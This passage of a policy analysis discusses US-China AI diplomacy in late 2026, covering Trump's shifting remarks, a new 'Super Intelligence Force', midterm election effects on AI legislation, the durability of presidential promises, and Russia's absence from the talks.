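On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also said, "we oppose any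 form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

Trump's tone changed more than his position. He had said "We can put guardrails" in Ireland the day before he used the word "hoax", so he was already open to the idea before November. Throughout the autumn he objected to anything that might make the United States lose its lead. He did become more willing to say that AI could be dangerous, which helps foreign negotiators, because a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give anything up for protection from it.

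The task force is better evidence than the adjectives because others can hold its leader responsible. Trump chose an intelligence chief, Clayton, to lead it. This may mean that Trump is more worried about foreign spies and hackers than about American companies losing control of their models, but that is only a guess based on Clayton's job. If the task force started inspecting internal models at American laboratories, other governments would have good reason to think Trump's views had changed.

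Voters may have influenced him as well. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. None of the three issues concerns Burnham's main worry, AI escaping human control, so the election gave Congress only an indirect mandate to address it.

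According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats take control in January, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. Even without a new law, subpoenas could force companies to reveal how much of their research AI now does.

Congress could also make a deal with China harder. ABC News reported that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. If these bills became law, Trump could not relax the November rule as easily in return for Chinese restraint. But the next president would find it harder to drop a promise that Congress had written into law.

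Trump's officials also disagree with each other. Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not. According to AsiaOne, Trump said that one side "wants to be friendly with China" while the other "wants to have a blowup", and called both views "acceptable". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably be unsure which view would prevail a month later.

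### What a promise is worth after an election

American presidents often undo their predecessors' work. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report their largest training runs to the government. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons has survived one change of president, but it required almost nothing new of the United States.

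An agreement that lasts only until 2029 could still be valuable if the danger comes soon. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, a two-year agreement would cover much of the period when governments most need one. If Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, the agreement would end long before then.

The value of an American promise also depends on what China gives in return. China would lose very little if it joined the incident channel and a new president stopped answering it, but it could not take back what American inspectors had learned in its best laboratories. China should therefore ask for a stronger commitment, such as a Senate-approved treaty, before making concessions it cannot reverse. Even then, a president could usually withdraw from the treaty after giving notice. If AI's time horizon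 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would roughly triple during a six-month notice period.

China's promises are less exposed to elections. Xi has had no term limit as president since 2018 and could remain leader after the Communist Party's congress in 2027. But a leader who stays in power can still change his mind. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall for a while, but in 2018, with Xi still in power, a senior American intelligence official said that China was breaking the agreement.

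The party does not publish its private discussions, so we have far less evidence of debate among China's leaders than of the quarrels in Washington. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has compared AI safety to a car's brakes, which suggests that at least one senior leader wants to present safety as a condition of progress. The cabinet's legislative plans included an AI law in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. The omission suggests that officials disagreed about the law or decided that growth was more urgent, but neither it nor Ding's remark shows who argued for what.

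The difference in openness puts American negotiators at a disadvantage. Chinese officials could read about the dispute over Megaspeed within days, while Americans have to infer Beijing's disagreements from speeches and the absence of certain laws. Americans may also mistake silence for unity. If a faction in Beijing favours limits on AI, Washington could strengthen it by offering something the faction can show its rivals, but American officials first have to find out whether such a faction exists.

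### Russia outside the talks

Russia takes no part in the US-China dialogue or incident channel. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but does not mention AI.

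Putin nevertheless told reporters that the three had discussed AI and all broadly agreed on the need to prevent security threats from some of its uses, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. Xiong (2026), in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, reports only that Putin offered to work with the others on AI governance, and attributes no remark on AI to Xi or Trump. Asked by a journalist what would happen next, Putin replied that only God knew, according to the Russian newspaper Zavtra.

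Russia's position is closer to China's than to the United States'. In September Putin welcomed a Chinese initiative for countries to develop AI and prevent its risks together, RIA Novosti reported. A month later his deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov objected to the US renaming AI "super intelligence", which he saw as part of a strategy to "win the AI race", according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In 2017 Putin offered to share Russia's knowledge if it led in AI. At a conference in November 2025 he instead stressed the need to protect Russia's own research, according to TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*.

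In Shenzhen, Putin claimed that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT. He may have meant energy, since he said the same day that Russia had the electricity to develop AI and world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal (Moscow 24). Russia has no company near the frontier and little of the world's AI computing power. An agreement to limit frontier training could therefore begin without Russia, though Russia would need to join before anyone moved a large project there.

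Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country, but the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons covers only the United States and China. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could let a few officers in a bunker launch missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership in Moscow, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in operation. Perimeter still leaves the launch to people, but a promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons has an important gap if it does not cover Russia.

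The three countries could fill this gap through the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that they promised in the Shenzhen declaration. The United States and China could begin by asking Russia to accept the single sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. But before the Shenzhen summit, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a state institute in Moscow, told Lenta.ru that the three leaders should not discuss AI in critical weapons systems there. Russia may also ask for a concession in return, perhaps over Ukraine, that neither Washington nor Beijing would want to make for a sentence about AI.
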